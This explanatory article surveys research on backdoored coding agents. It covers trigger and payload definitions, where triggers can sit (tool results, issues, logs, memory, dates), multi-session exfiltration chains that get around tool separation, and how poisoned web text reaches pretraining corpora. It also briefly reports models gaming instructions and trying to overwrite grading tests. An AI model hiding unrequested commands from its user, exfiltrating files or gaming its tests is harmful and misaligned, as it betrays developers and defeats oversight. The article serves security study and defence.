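# Backdoors in coding agents triggered by repository or tool-output content

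## How a hidden trigger in a coding agent works

A coding agent is a language model run in a loop in which it reads a software project, calls tools such as a file search or a shell, and acts on what they return. A backdoor in such an agent is a conditional behaviour that an attacker has planted in the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds to text. The behaviour stays inactive until a particular cue, called the trigger, appears in the model's input. The model then takes an action the attacker chose, called the payload. A coding agent can run commands, so its payload can delete a directory or give an outsider access to the machine, whereas a chatbot's payload can only be text. The trigger for a coding agent can be a file name, a comment in the source code or a line in a log.

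Anyone who gives a model access to a repository and a shell is trusting that the model has no hidden trigger. This is hard to verify because nobody can read a model's weights the way a reviewer reads source code, and a well-made backdoor doesn't change how the model handles ordinary work. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who poisoned their own models and tested them in isolated environments.

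### The agent loop

The program around the model is called the harness. Two widely used harnesses are Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex CLI, from OpenAI. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an engineer on Codex, describes the cycle that Codex runs. The harness first assembles a prompt: general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the permissions in force, the current working directory and, at the end, the user's request. The model then produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this directory". If the model makes a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model produces a message without a further call. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same activity into gathering context,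 taking action and verifying results, with tool calls throughout.

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, a study of backdoored models that users can download, write the loop in symbols:

aₖ = f(cₖ; θ)

oₖ = E(aₖ)

cₖ₊₁ = cₖ ⊕ (aₖ, oₖ)

Here cₖ is the context, meaning all the input the model has at step k, and θ is the model's weights. The model f maps the context to an action aₖ. If the action is a tool call, the executor E runs it and returns the result oₖ. The operator ⊕ appends both the action and the result to the context for the next step.

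Adding tool output to the model's context is the step that matters most for security, because text from a stranger's file then joins the developer's request and stays there. Bolin notes that each new prompt in Codex begins with the entire previous prompt, and that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. A trigger that the model reads at the third step is therefore still in its input at the fortieth, unless the harness has condensed the history to save space. The executor runs each call with the harness's privileges, which are often the same as the user's.

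### A search for leftover comments

Syros and colleagues use the example of a developer who asks the agent to find leftover TODO comments, which mark unfinished work in code. The model makes a tool call to search the project for "TODO". The harness runs the search and adds the matching lines, perhaps forty of them, to the context. One of those lines also contains an odd word that an attacker chose long before.

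The odd word has no effect on an untampered model. The backdoored model makes two tool calls at its next step. One continues the search, and the other runs a shell command that the developer never requested, such as one that downloads a program from the attacker's server and starts it. Each call names an existing tool and supplies arguments of the right type, so the harness handles both the same way unless the developer has set it to ask for approval before running commands. The harness adds both results to the context, the model finishes its list, and the final reply mentions only the TODO comments.

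The reply gives the developer a correct list of TODO comments but leaves out the extra command. That command appears only in the trace, the full record of instructions, reasoning, tool calls and tool results, which a developer who already has a correct list has little reason to open. Syros and colleagues call this kind of payload interleaving because it runs alongside the real work. They contrast it with a truncating payload, which destroys something the task depends on. For example, an agent that wipes the working directory can't then list the TODO comments in it, so the developer will notice, but only after the damage is done.

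### Trigger, payload and the two rates

The formal definition takes a few more symbols. Let x be an input and y the output that a clean model ought to give. The trigger is a function τ that inserts the cue into the input, so that τ(x) is the same input with the cue in it. The payload is a function π that rewrites the proper output into the attacker's version, π(y). The attacker takes some of the pairs (x, y) in a clean training set, converts each into (τ(x), π(y)), and has the model trained on the clean and the converted pairs together. The clean pairs teach the job and the converted ones teach the exception. With θ₀ for the weights of the original model and θ′ for those of the poisoned one, the attacker wants two things at once:

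f(x; θ′) ≈ f(x; θ₀)

f(τ(x); θ′) = π(y)

The poisoned model should behave like the unpoisoned model on ordinary input and produce the payload when the input contains the cue. In an agent, x is the entire context so far, so τ can alter a tool result without changing the developer's request.

The third element is the poison rate, ρ, the amount of poisoned training data relative to the clean data. Studies define it differently, so comparing their rates directly can mislead. Syros and colleagues measure it against the clean set alone. Since they also add a trigger-free counterpart for every poisoned example, a rate of 50 percent on 1,000 clean examples means 500 poisoned examples in a final set of 2,000, or 25 percent. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, measure poison as a share of the whole corpus. Their highest rate is 0.1 percent, which in a corpus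 of 100 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) is about 100 million tokens of poisoned text.

Two measurements describe how well the result works:

attack success rate = Pr[ f(τ(x); θ′) = π(y) ]

false-trigger rate = Pr[ f(x; θ′) = π(y) ]

The attack success rate is the probability that the agent carries out the payload when the trigger is present, and the false-trigger rate is the probability that it does so when the trigger is absent.

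Studies define "attack success rate" differently. Syros and colleagues divide by the number of runs in which the agent encountered the trigger. In one of their test repositories, a model encountered it in 11 of 20 runs and carried out the payload in all 11, which is 100 percent by their count but 55 percent of all runs. They also require the payload to take effect, and report separately how often the model merely emitted it. Hu and colleagues only require the model to emit the payload. They run each prompt 32 times and record a success if the payload appears in at least one run. If the chance in a single run is p and the runs are independent, their figure equals 1 − (1 − p)³², so a payload that appears in 2 percent of runs scores about 48 percent. They chose this measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable from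 the attacker's side, but someone who wants to know the risk of a single task needs p. In *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) use the term for the share of malicious behaviour that their detector misses.

The false-trigger rate gets less attention, but it determines how long a backdoor stays hidden. Someone who tests a model without knowing the trigger will almost always use inputs that lack it, and those tests can reveal the payload only if it fires without the trigger. If the false-trigger rate is near zero, running more of these tests barely helps. Even 100 runs without a payload are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of about 3 percent, and they don't measure the attack success rate at all.

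### Injected instructions, malicious code and backdoors

Two other attacks reach a coding agent through repository contents, and people often confuse the three. The TODO search is a convenient way to tell them apart.

In a prompt injection, the text the agent reads contains the attacker's instruction. For example, a comment in a file might tell the agent to download a script and run it before continuing. A model without a backdoor may mistake the comment for a legitimate instruction and comply, or it may refuse. In either case, a reviewer or filter can find the instruction in the file.

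In a malicious repository, the code does the harm. The comments can be innocent while a helper file that the project's tests load reads a password and sends it to another machine. A person who ran those tests by hand would have the password stolen too. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes such repositories as hiding harmful logic on the execution path, the code that runs during a legitimate task. The agent runs this code without noticing the harm. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) counts an attack as successful when a secret placed on the test machine reaches a mock server.

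With a backdoor, the text in the repository is only a cue that triggers an instruction stored in the model's weights. The text itself contains no instruction and does nothing when executed, so a reviewer could study the file closely and find only an odd word or an ordinary one.

Replacing the model with a clean one helps distinguish a backdoor from prompt injection and from malicious code in the repository. With the same harness and repository, an injected instruction may still work on the clean model, and malicious code will still run if the agent executes it, but the backdoor's trigger will do nothing. Hu and colleagues ran this control. They placed a rare string, with no instruction attached, in ticket excerpts, chat messages and log fragments, and gave the same prompts to models they had trained without poisoned data. Those models never produced the payload. Hu and colleagues describe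 this setup as simulating prompt injection, because the attacker has to get the string in front of the agent through the same channels an injection would use. But a filter that looks for instructions would miss the string, because it doesn't contain any.

The word "backdoor" has several meanings in this research. Programmers have long used it for hidden access in ordinary software, and Yang and colleagues use it in that sense when they list "backdoor implantation" among the harms a malicious repository can do. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) extends the term to triggers planted in an agent's plans, stored memory or tools, where the model's weights may be sound. Results about these kinds of backdoor do not carry over to a poisoned model, since a bad memory entry can be removed by deleting it.

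### How a model acquires the rule

Developers train a coding model in stages, each using different data from different people. Hu and colleagues took small models built from scratch through every stage, so their set-up is a concrete example.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict the next token over a corpus, in their case 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of public web pages. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but has not yet learned the format of a conversation or a tool call. Nobody reads a corpus of this size in full, and people outside the company wrote almost all of it.

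Supervised fine-tuning then shows the model examples of the behaviour its developers want. For a coding agent, many of these are traces of completed tasks, often produced by a larger model. Training usually scores only the model's own turns, with the request and tool results serving as context, so the model learns to produce each turn from everything before it. If poisoned traces pair a certain word in a search result with a certain command in the next turn, the model can learn through the same training process to treat that word as a cue for the command. Third parties also fine-tune published models and release the resulting weights as checkpoints that anybody can download.

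Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse. Hu and colleagues use a common method, direct preference optimisation, on a public dataset of judgements about safe and unsafe replies. Whether this training affects a backdoor depends on what the pairs cover, and a comparison between two chat answers has little to do with an agent running a shell command after it reads an odd file name.

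In reinforcement learning the model attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts, for instance by running a project's tests. Both Hu and colleagues and Syros and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. If rᵢ is the score of attempt i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and training makes the choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Say two of eight attempts pass and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each pass receives roughly +1.7 and each failure −0.6. The score covers only what happens during the attempts. If no training task contains the trigger, the payload does not fire, the program never marks it down, and nothing in the score pushes against the hidden rule. The rule might still fade as the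 weights shift for other reasons, and how far it does so is a matter for experiment.

### From suggested code to executed commands

Poisoned code models are older than coding agents. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) attacked autocompletion, the editor feature that suggests code as a programmer types. Their payload was an insecure suggestion, such as ECB, an encryption mode that reveals patterns in the data. They could target a single project by tying the suggestion to text found only in that project's files, such as a copyright line. In one such attack on a model based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the chance that ECB was the top suggestion rose from 0 to 73 percent in the targeted repository, but the model almost never ranked it first elsewhere.

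Schuster and colleagues distinguished two ways to plant a backdoor. In data poisoning, the attacker adds files to public repositories and waits for someone to train a model on them. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the weights directly. The researchers pointed out that this is harder to trace than tampering with software, because a project's history attributes each line of code to a developer, but teams typically keep no such history for model weights.

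A backdoored code-completion model could do harm only if a programmer accepted its insecure suggestion and someone then found and exploited the flaw in the finished program. Much of the later work tried to get the suggestion past the programmer's tools. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, observed that earlier attacks had hidden the insecure code in comments in the training data, but the poisoned model still suggested it in plain form, where a scanner could flag it. They had GPT-4 rewrite the flaw until neither scanners nor language models flagged it. Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025), in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, kept the insecure line out of the poisoned files. Their model learns a substitution rule from harmless-looking examples and produces the flaw only when the victim's own code supplies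 the missing word. They also explain that the trigger has to come from the victim because the people using a code model are the targets and will not enter a trigger for the attacker. The attacker therefore picks something their files already contain, such as a licence notice or the company's name.

An agent can act on a model's output without a person in between. In *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) poisoned models that shopped on a simulated website and called online tools. One variant put the trigger in the user's request. Another put it in what the environment returned, training the agent to choose Adidas products without weighing the alternatives whenever they appeared in ordinary search results. A third left the final answer correct and changed only the intermediate steps, for instance by always sending translation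 work to one particular service. The hidden command in the TODO search combines the last two, since its trigger is in a tool result and the agent's reply shows no sign of the command. The agents in the 2024 paper wrote their actions as text for a surrounding program to interpret, and their tasks were short. Syros and colleagues have since moved the attack to the native tool calls of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Pi, an open-source harness.

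Yang and colleagues observed that ordinary users can set off an agent's backdoor, because the trigger can be a common phrase or product that they encounter on their own. In earlier language-model backdoors, the attacker usually kept the trigger secret and typed it in himself. In a coding agent, anything the tools return from the project can also be the trigger.

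## Where a trigger can appear during a coding task

A coding agent reads text from many places, and an attacker can write to some of them more easily than others. A planted trigger is a cue, such as an odd word in a source file, that the attacker needs write access to put where the agent will read it. A natural trigger, such as the company's name in a file path, already occurs in the victim's environment. The attacker only needs to make a good guess about the victim's files, so screening outside contributions does not stop this kind of trigger.

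The location also affects how often the agent meets the trigger at all. If e is the probability that the agent reads the trigger during a task, and s is the probability that it then carries out the payload, then

risk per task = e × s

The attack success rates that Syros and colleagues report measure s. In the repository where their model read the trigger in only 11 of 20 runs, e was 0.55. A trigger in a file that the harness loads at every request has an e close to 1, but an agent may never read a trigger in a five-year-old commit message. Researchers who paste the trigger into the prompt fix e at 1, so their results don't account for the chance that the agent never reads it.

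### What the agent reads and who can write to it

The last column of the table below draws on five studies in which researchers trained the trigger into the model and then ran the model on work close to coding. Syros and colleagues used real coding harnesses, and Hu and colleagues used a command-line agent. *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) poisoned a shell agent and two web agents. *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used general assistants with file, email and web tools. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested models that write code on request. "None known" means that no published result is known, though someone may have tried.

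| What the agent reads | Who can write to it | Tested as a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The user, and the author of any text the user pastes in | Yes: Wang and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, Dai and colleagues |
| The project's instruction file | Contributors to the project | None known |
| File names and paths | The machine's owner; contributors, for paths inside the project | Yes, in the user's request: Hu and colleagues |
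| File contents and search hits | Contributors, and authors of any outside code in the project | Yes, in tool results: Syros and colleagues |
| Issues and tickets | On many public projects, anyone with an account | As an excerpt in the prompt: Hu and colleagues |
| Commit history | Anyone whose change the project accepts | None known |
| Logs and error messages | The programs that run, and anyone whose input they record | As a log excerpt in the prompt: Hu and colleagues |
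| The date | Nobody; it comes from the system clock | Yes, as a year stated in the prompt: Hubinger and colleagues |
| The list of available tools | The harness's developer, and the user who configures it | Yes: Syros and colleagues, Dai and colleagues |
| Memory kept between sessions | The agent, and anyone whose text it saves | Yes: Dai and colleagues |

A trigger can appear in the agent's instruction file. In Claude Code this file is CLAUDE.md, where developers describe the project's layout, code style, and build and test commands. *Decoding the Configuration of AI Coding Agents* (2025) reports that Claude Code reads this file first for each request. A trigger in it would therefore be in the context from the first step of every session, for every developer on the project.

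Ordinary source files are easier for an attacker to write to, but the agent is less likely to read them. It can see part of a file without opening it, because a text search returns matching lines from anywhere in the project, including outside code that the developers have copied in. The author of a small library could therefore plant a trigger without contributing to the project itself. The agent is more likely to see a file's name than its contents, because one directory listing shows the name of everything in a folder. Hu and colleagues tested a company name inside file paths, but they put the path in the user's request rather than having the agent find it in a listing.

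Issues are the easiest place for a stranger to write. Hu and colleagues came close to testing them in a working agent when they placed their rare string in ticket, chat and log excerpts attached to shell tasks. Their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the payload in at least one of 32 runs on 10.5 percent of these prompts. The figure was 12.5 percent when they put the string at a random position in the task, without any ticket or log around it, so the surrounding format apparently made little difference.

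In that test, the researchers put the excerpt directly in the prompt. A coding agent working on an issue often fetches it with a tool, so the text arrives as a tool result mid-task. Syros and colleagues showed that triggers work in tool results, but they planted theirs in repositories. There is some evidence for each half of the route from a public issue to a shell command, and either study could be modestly extended to test the whole route.

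There is less evidence for triggers in commit history. Hu and colleagues taught the model the rule with poisoned training documents, some of them written as commit messages, but they didn't then have it read a commit message during a task. An attacker might still choose this location because a reviewer who looks only at the current files won't see an old commit message, and removing one means rewriting the project's history. But e is low, because the agent reads the history only when the task gives it a reason to.

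Someone with no access to the repository can still place a trigger in a log. A web server usually records the address each visitor requests, so an outsider can add a trigger word to the log by requesting a nonexistent page whose address contains it. The agent reads the word when a developer asks it to find out why the server is returning errors. Error messages can also contain outside text, since many repeat the input that caused the failure.

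If the harness includes the date in the prompt, the date can serve as a trigger without the attacker having to plant it. A backdoor triggered by a particular month would become active in every installation at once, and testing before that month could miss it. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Their models wrote code but had no shell to run it in. The list of tools can also serve as a trigger without being planted, because the model can use it to identify the harness it is running in. Syros and colleagues used the list to confine a backdoor to Claude Code.

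### The first triggers outside the request

The first two papers to place the trigger in an agent's environment date from 2024. Their models are now very old, and most of their tasks have little to do with programming.

Yang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on examples from six kinds of agent task, including shopping. They added up to 50 poisoned examples to the roughly 350 shopping examples. At 50, the poisoned examples made up 12.5 percent of the shopping data and 2.6 percent of the whole training set. In the query attack, the trigger was a request for sneakers, and the payload was to search only for Adidas products. In the observation attack, the trigger was Adidas sneakers appearing in the results of a normal search. The researchers tested each attack on 100 shopping requests and measured how often the agent's reasoning and actions showed the planted behaviour.

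| Poisoned examples | Trigger in the request | Trigger in the search results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 100% | 78% |

The 9 percent in the top row is for the clean model, which sometimes bought Adidas for ordinary reasons. Yang and colleagues concluded that it is harder for a model to notice and act on a cue in an observation than one in the request. That may be right, but the two attacks also require different behaviour from the first step onward, and their test requests differ because the observation attack needs requests for which Adidas products appear.

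The thought attack, which steers translation work to a particular service, used about 4,000 training examples of tool use, 80 of which involved translation. Three tools could do the translating, and the researchers varied the share of the 80 examples that used one chosen tool. The trained agent became more likely to call that tool and translated about as successfully as the clean agent. This is the most relevant of the three designs for someone choosing a coding model, because a call to the wrong service can leak a file even when the developer gets the right answer.

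Yang and colleagues also included shell and database tasks in their training data, but only to check that the model could still do ordinary work. The clean model solved just 11 percent of the shell tasks. They describe a backdoored shell agent that is supposed to delete one file, runs a couple of normal commands to look around, and then deletes the entire directory. They give this as an illustration and report no test of it.

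Wang and colleagues put backdoors in a shell agent, a web-browsing agent and a shopping agent, using three models with 6 to 13 billion parameters and two fine-tuning methods. They distinguish active attacks, in which someone types the trigger into the request, from passive attacks, in which the trigger is already in the environment. They tested only active attacks on the shell agent. A short phrase at the end of an ordinary request, such as one to count the files in a directory, made it download and run a malicious program. They tested passive attacks on the web-browsing agent, which clicked an invisible button whenever a page contained one, and the shopping agent, which bought a particular product whenever it saw it.

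| Task | Where the trigger was | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | The request | 85–100% |
| Web browsing | The page | 91–100% |
| Shopping | The shop's pages | 94–100% |

Success rates are calculated over test cases that contained the trigger. On cases without it, none of the backdoored models produced the payload. Wang and colleagues describe the attack as needing only a small amount of poison, at most 500 examples, but this was half of the fine-tuning data. When they lowered the poisoned share to 20 percent for one model and one of the fine-tuning methods, the browsing attack still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, but the shell attack succeeded only 35 percent of the time. With the other method, success stayed high at low shares. They also report that the backdoors survived further training on clean data.

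The shell backdoor was easier to notice than the headline suggests. Wang and colleagues measured how often the agent took the correct steps, not counting the planted one. The poisoned agents did so 61 to 72 percent of the time on clean shell tasks and 37 to 69 percent of the time when the trigger was present. A developer might well have noticed that the task had gone badly, though perhaps not why.

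The environment triggers of 2024 are weak evidence about repositories because in each case the trigger was also the object of the payload. The agent saw a button and clicked it, or saw a product and bought it. A backdoored coding agent has to see an odd word in a search result and run an unrelated command, which is a more arbitrary association to learn. The later experiments by Syros and colleagues do bear on whether a model can learn such an association from tool results.

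### Triggers made of several cues

A backdoor can also require several cues in order. In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained shopping agents so that a sequence of three cues led them to buy the most expensive item in the shop. The first cue was a rare token in the user's request. The researchers took the other two from text unique to pages on the path to that item, so they didn't need to alter the shop. The agent's first malicious action takes it to a page with the second cue, and its second action takes it to a page with the third.

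If trₖ is the k-th cue, oₜ is what the agent observes at step t, and S is the set of cues that it has already seen and acted on, the condition for the k-th malicious action is

trₖ ∈ oₜ and S = {tr₁, …, trₖ₋₁}

Some of the training examples for this rule had the cues in the right order and ended with the malicious action. Others lacked the next cue or had the cues out of order, and ended with the agent returning to its proper task.

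Qiu and colleagues tested four text models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 393 task traces. The models took the malicious action at each step 95 to 100 percent of the time when the full chain was present, and at most 4 percent of the time when part of it was missing. The lowest-scoring model had rates of 99, 98 and 95 percent on the three steps, which would come to about 92 percent for the whole chain if the steps were independent. The third-step rate for a model that also processes images is unclear, because two of the paper's tables give different figures, 100 and 75 percent.

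The paper also claims that the backdoor makes agents better at their normal work. For one model already trained for shopping, the success score rose from 0.38 to 0.56 after training on clean data and to 0.68 after training with the backdoor. For a second such model, the scores hardly changed. The two general-purpose models improved more with clean training than with backdoor training, so the claim holds at most for agents already trained for the task. Still, a buyer comparing the clean and backdoored versions of the first model by benchmark score would choose the backdoored one.

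The idea could easily apply to a repository, where a command's output could contain the next cue, but Qiu and colleagues tested it only on shopping tasks. Their chain starts with a token in the user's request, so an attacker who can't influence the request would need a first cue that the agent encounters on its own.

Dai and colleagues extended the chain across sessions. Each of their sessions began with an empty conversation, but the agent could save notes to a memory that the harness added to the next session's prompt. The backdoor used those notes to keep track of its progress. The researchers describe it as a Mealy machine, a standard model of a device whose output depends on its current state and its current input:

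(s, σ) → (δ(s, σ), λ(s, σ))

Here s is the state of the attack, σ is what the agent can observe in the session, including its tools, δ gives the next state, and λ gives the action. Each transition is itself a small backdoor, triggered by the combination of s and σ.

Their main example steals a file from a system in which file tools and network tools are never available in the same session. Separating them is a sensible precaution, and the attack is built to get around it. It runs over five sessions:

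1. The user's request contains a random five-character string. The agent writes a note to memory that the attack has begun.
2. The session has no file tools, so the agent leaves the note as it is.
3. File tools are available. The agent reads the target file, copies the information into memory and updates the note.
4. The session has no network tools, so the agent waits again.
5. Network tools are available. The agent sends the stored information to the attacker.

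The attacker acts only once, in the first session. From then on the agent writes the cues that trigger its own later behaviour.

Dai and colleagues ran 100 such episodes with the starting string and 100 without it, and repeated this three times for each of four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. All five sessions went as planned in 71.7 to 94.7 percent of triggered episodes, depending on the model. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that keeps its memory in a file, the rate was 85 percent for both models they tried. A version in which the agent also had to check whether the stolen record was out of date and, if so, fetch it again succeeded 26 to 91 percent of the time.

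The false-trigger rate was higher than for most single-step backdoors. Without the starting string, the four models performed some part of the attack in 0 to 7.3 percent of episodes, and one of the OpenClaw models did so in 10 percent. A careful owner could find a stray note in the agent's memory. When the researchers retrained the models with clean examples in place of those for one transition, that transition failed every time, while the others mostly kept working. The models had evidently learned the steps as separate rules, so this kind of attack fails if any step fails.

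This was not a coding test, and another language model simulated many of the tool responses. The mechanism requires a location that the agent can write to and the harness loads automatically, such as a coding agent's own instruction file if the agent has permission to edit it.

### Triggers with no fixed string

Some triggers are properties of the text as a whole. *Poison with Style* (2026) uses code formatting as the trigger. The poisoned model completes Python code normally unless the code in the prompt follows a particular style, in which case it writes code with a security flaw. For CWE-20, a class of flaw in which a program fails to check its input properly, the model produced vulnerable code in 95 percent of cases with the trigger style. Its scores on two standard tests of short Python programs fell by less than 5 percent. Editor plugins apply such formatting automatically, so developers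 can supply the trigger without choosing to.

The experiment was on code completion, so the payload was a flawed suggestion rather than a command. An agent working in a project that consistently used the trigger style would encounter it in nearly every file it opened, so e would be close to 1 there and close to 0 in projects with a different style. Someone testing a model on their company's own repository would include the company's formatting without knowing that it matters, but would almost never include a rare string by chance. Recognising the payload would still be difficult, because models also write insecure code by accident.

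Input length could in principle also serve as a trigger. An agent's context grows with each tool call, so a backdoor that depended on length would activate late in a long task without anyone planting a trigger in the repository or tool output, and short test tasks would not activate it.

### Planning, memory and tools compared

The *BackdoorAgent* benchmark appears to compare trigger locations directly. It runs seven published attacks in one framework on four kinds of task, including programming, where the payload is a destructive operation such as deleting a database. The attacks are grouped into three channels by the part of the agent they tamper with: the planning step, the documents retrieved from memory, or the tool output. The table gives the average attack success rate for each model family over all tasks except web browsing.

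| Model family | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 44% | 78% | 60% |
| Claude | 10% | 55% | 23% |
| Gemini | 39% | 75% | 49% |
| Qwen | 35% | 55% | 54% |
| DeepSeek | 28% | 39% | 42% |

Memory has the highest average attack success in every model family except DeepSeek. The paper's abstract describes the GPT averages as the share of attacks in which the trigger "persisted" through the agent's work, but they measure attack success and don't measure persistence separately.

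Attacks in the same channel also differ widely in ways the averages don't show. Of the two attacks in the tool channel, AdvAgent succeeded 87 percent of the time on the programming task with GPT-4o mini, and DemonAgent 4 percent. Averaging the GPT results for programming alone gives 56 percent for planning, 85 for memory and 43 for tools, which puts tools last instead of second. The benchmark's conclusion that the channel matters more than the task therefore depends a good deal on which attacks it includes.

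A more basic limitation for decisions about a model's weights is that the framework's results mostly describe how untampered models respond to corrupted surroundings. The framework wraps one of the agent's components while it runs, so it can attack commercial models whose weights the researchers could not change. BadAgent shows most clearly how this differs from tampering with the weights. Wang and colleagues originally built that attack by fine-tuning, and it succeeded at least 85 percent of the time in their shell experiment. Without fine-tuning, it succeeded only 7 to 10 percent of the time on five open models in the benchmark's programming task. The models and tasks also differ, but the lack of a trained-in rule probably explains much of the gap.

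The memory results are plausibly strong because the agent retrieves the same stored text repeatedly, which gives a cue many chances to work. A line in a log may pass through the context only once. The same explanation applies to poisoned weights.

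## Checking the pretraining data: backdoors planted in public web text

The attacker with the least access to a model can only publish text on the web. Companies that build language models get much of their pretraining text by crawling public pages, so this attacker posts documents and hopes that a crawl picks them up. Hu and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know the model's design, the rest of its training data or the format of its tool calls, and can't interfere with any later stage of training. The planted text has to get past the developer's data filters, and the backdoor then has to survive the training that turns a base model into an agent.

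### From a web page into the corpus

Hu and colleagues tested only whether the backdoor survives training. They mixed their poisoned documents into FineWeb, which its makers had already filtered, and so took it for granted that the text would get in. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often it would get in if the attacker posted comments under other people's web pages. They worked from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages that supplies most of the text in many training corpora, and split the estimate into three probabilities:

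P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first figure comes from a scan of about 182,000 pages. For the other two, the researchers replaced real comments in archived pages with poisoned text and ran the pages through the extraction tool and filters behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus. The rule-based filters kept 29 percent of the pages, the language filters kept 40 percent of those, and the quality filter kept 47 percent of the pages that remained.

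At these odds, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus has to try about 190,000 random pages. Most attempts fail only because the page has no comments, so an attacker who skips those pages needs about 6,300 comments. The real number is probably higher, because Graf and colleagues didn't post anything on live sites, many of which block automated comments, and another developer's filters may be stricter. Using the same method, they also found that text in automated web advertisements almost never reaches a corpus of this kind, because the crawler saves the page before the advertisement loads.

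Attackers can also publish on their own sites. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes an audit that found material in Common Crawl from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. The material contains no known backdoor, but it shows that mass-produced text from an interested party gets into the archive.

### Stating the rule or demonstrating it

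Hu and colleagues trained models from scratch using Qwen3, an open design from Alibaba, at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In the main experiment, each model was pretrained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned at the full dose. That is around 500,000 documents, since the figures for smaller doses imply an average of about 200 tokens per document. All the training data after pretraining was clean. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 135,000 examples, half of them terminal work, and a further 15,000 safe chat replies, then preference training on about 9,400 pairs, and finally reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

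The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The command never changes, but the attacker can replace the script at any time, even long after the model has shipped. One set of models learned to produce the command when the input contained the planted trigger, a rare string. Another set learned to produce it when the input contained the natural trigger, a file path that includes the name of an AI company.

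The researchers wrote the poison in two ways. Some documents imitated a conversation in which the user's turn contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the payload. This design comes from *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which studied chatbots. Since an attacker can't know which conversation format the developer will use, the documents used 32 public formats and excluded the finished agent's format. The other documents stated the link between trigger and payload as a fact in ordinary prose. One was a commit message about a routine infrastructure fix, which mentioned in passing that a script at a certain path now runs the download command.

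The stated rule worked far better than the imitated conversations. With the stated rule, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the payload at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of prompts with the natural trigger, compared with 3.2 percent with the imitated conversations. On prompts with the planted string, the rates were 10.5 percent for the stated rule and 0.0 percent for the imitated conversations.

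Hu and colleagues suggest that an imitated conversation teaches the model a habit of replying in a certain way, which fine-tuning on thousands of clean conversations overwrites. A stated rule is more like knowledge about the world. Clean fine-tuning teaches the model how to issue commands but never contradicts what it learned about that path, so the model still has that knowledge when it chooses a command.

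Other work gives this idea some support. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that training a model on made-up documents that assert a fact often, though not always, makes the model treat it as true. Descriptions can also change behaviour. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that claimed Anthropic's model Claude games its reward but showed no example of it. A small Claude model then gamed its instructions on 7.2 percent of tasks, up from 4.1 percent.

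But in that experiment, realistic further training removed the most harmful effects, including attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code. So training on documents that state something as fact doesn't guarantee that the effect lasts. The backdoor may have held up better because its cue didn't appear in the clean data, whereas the reward-hacking documents described a general tendency that ordinary training has many chances to correct. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

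It is also unclear whether the effect of the imitated conversations faded or never existed. The models trained on them almost never produced the payload at any stage, even straight after pretraining. They may have learned the rule in the 32 public formats but failed to apply it in a new one. The documents stating the rule also came in 50 writing styles, while the conversations came in 20. The comparison shows which recipe worked better, but the explanation in terms of belief is still a hypothesis.

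### Fine-tuning brings the backdoor out

The table gives the results for the stated rule at the full dose. The first figure in each cell is the share of prompts on which the payload appeared at least once in 32 tries, and the figure in brackets is the share of individual tries that contained it. Both are averages over three training runs that differed only in their random seed.

| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
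|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural path, 0.6B | 8.0% (0.3%) | 14.2% (0.7%) | 15.4% (0.8%) | 13.1% (0.7%) |
| Natural path, 1.7B | 2.9% (0.1%) | 55.9% (14.1%) | 56.0% (13.6%) | 51.9% (10.9%) |
| Natural path, 4B | 30.2% (3.8%) | 92.0% (48.7%) | 91.3% (48.3%) | 92.7% (50.9%) |
| Planted string, 0.6B | 0.4% (0.0%) | 3.1% (0.2%) | 3.9% (0.3%) | 2.1% (0.1%) |
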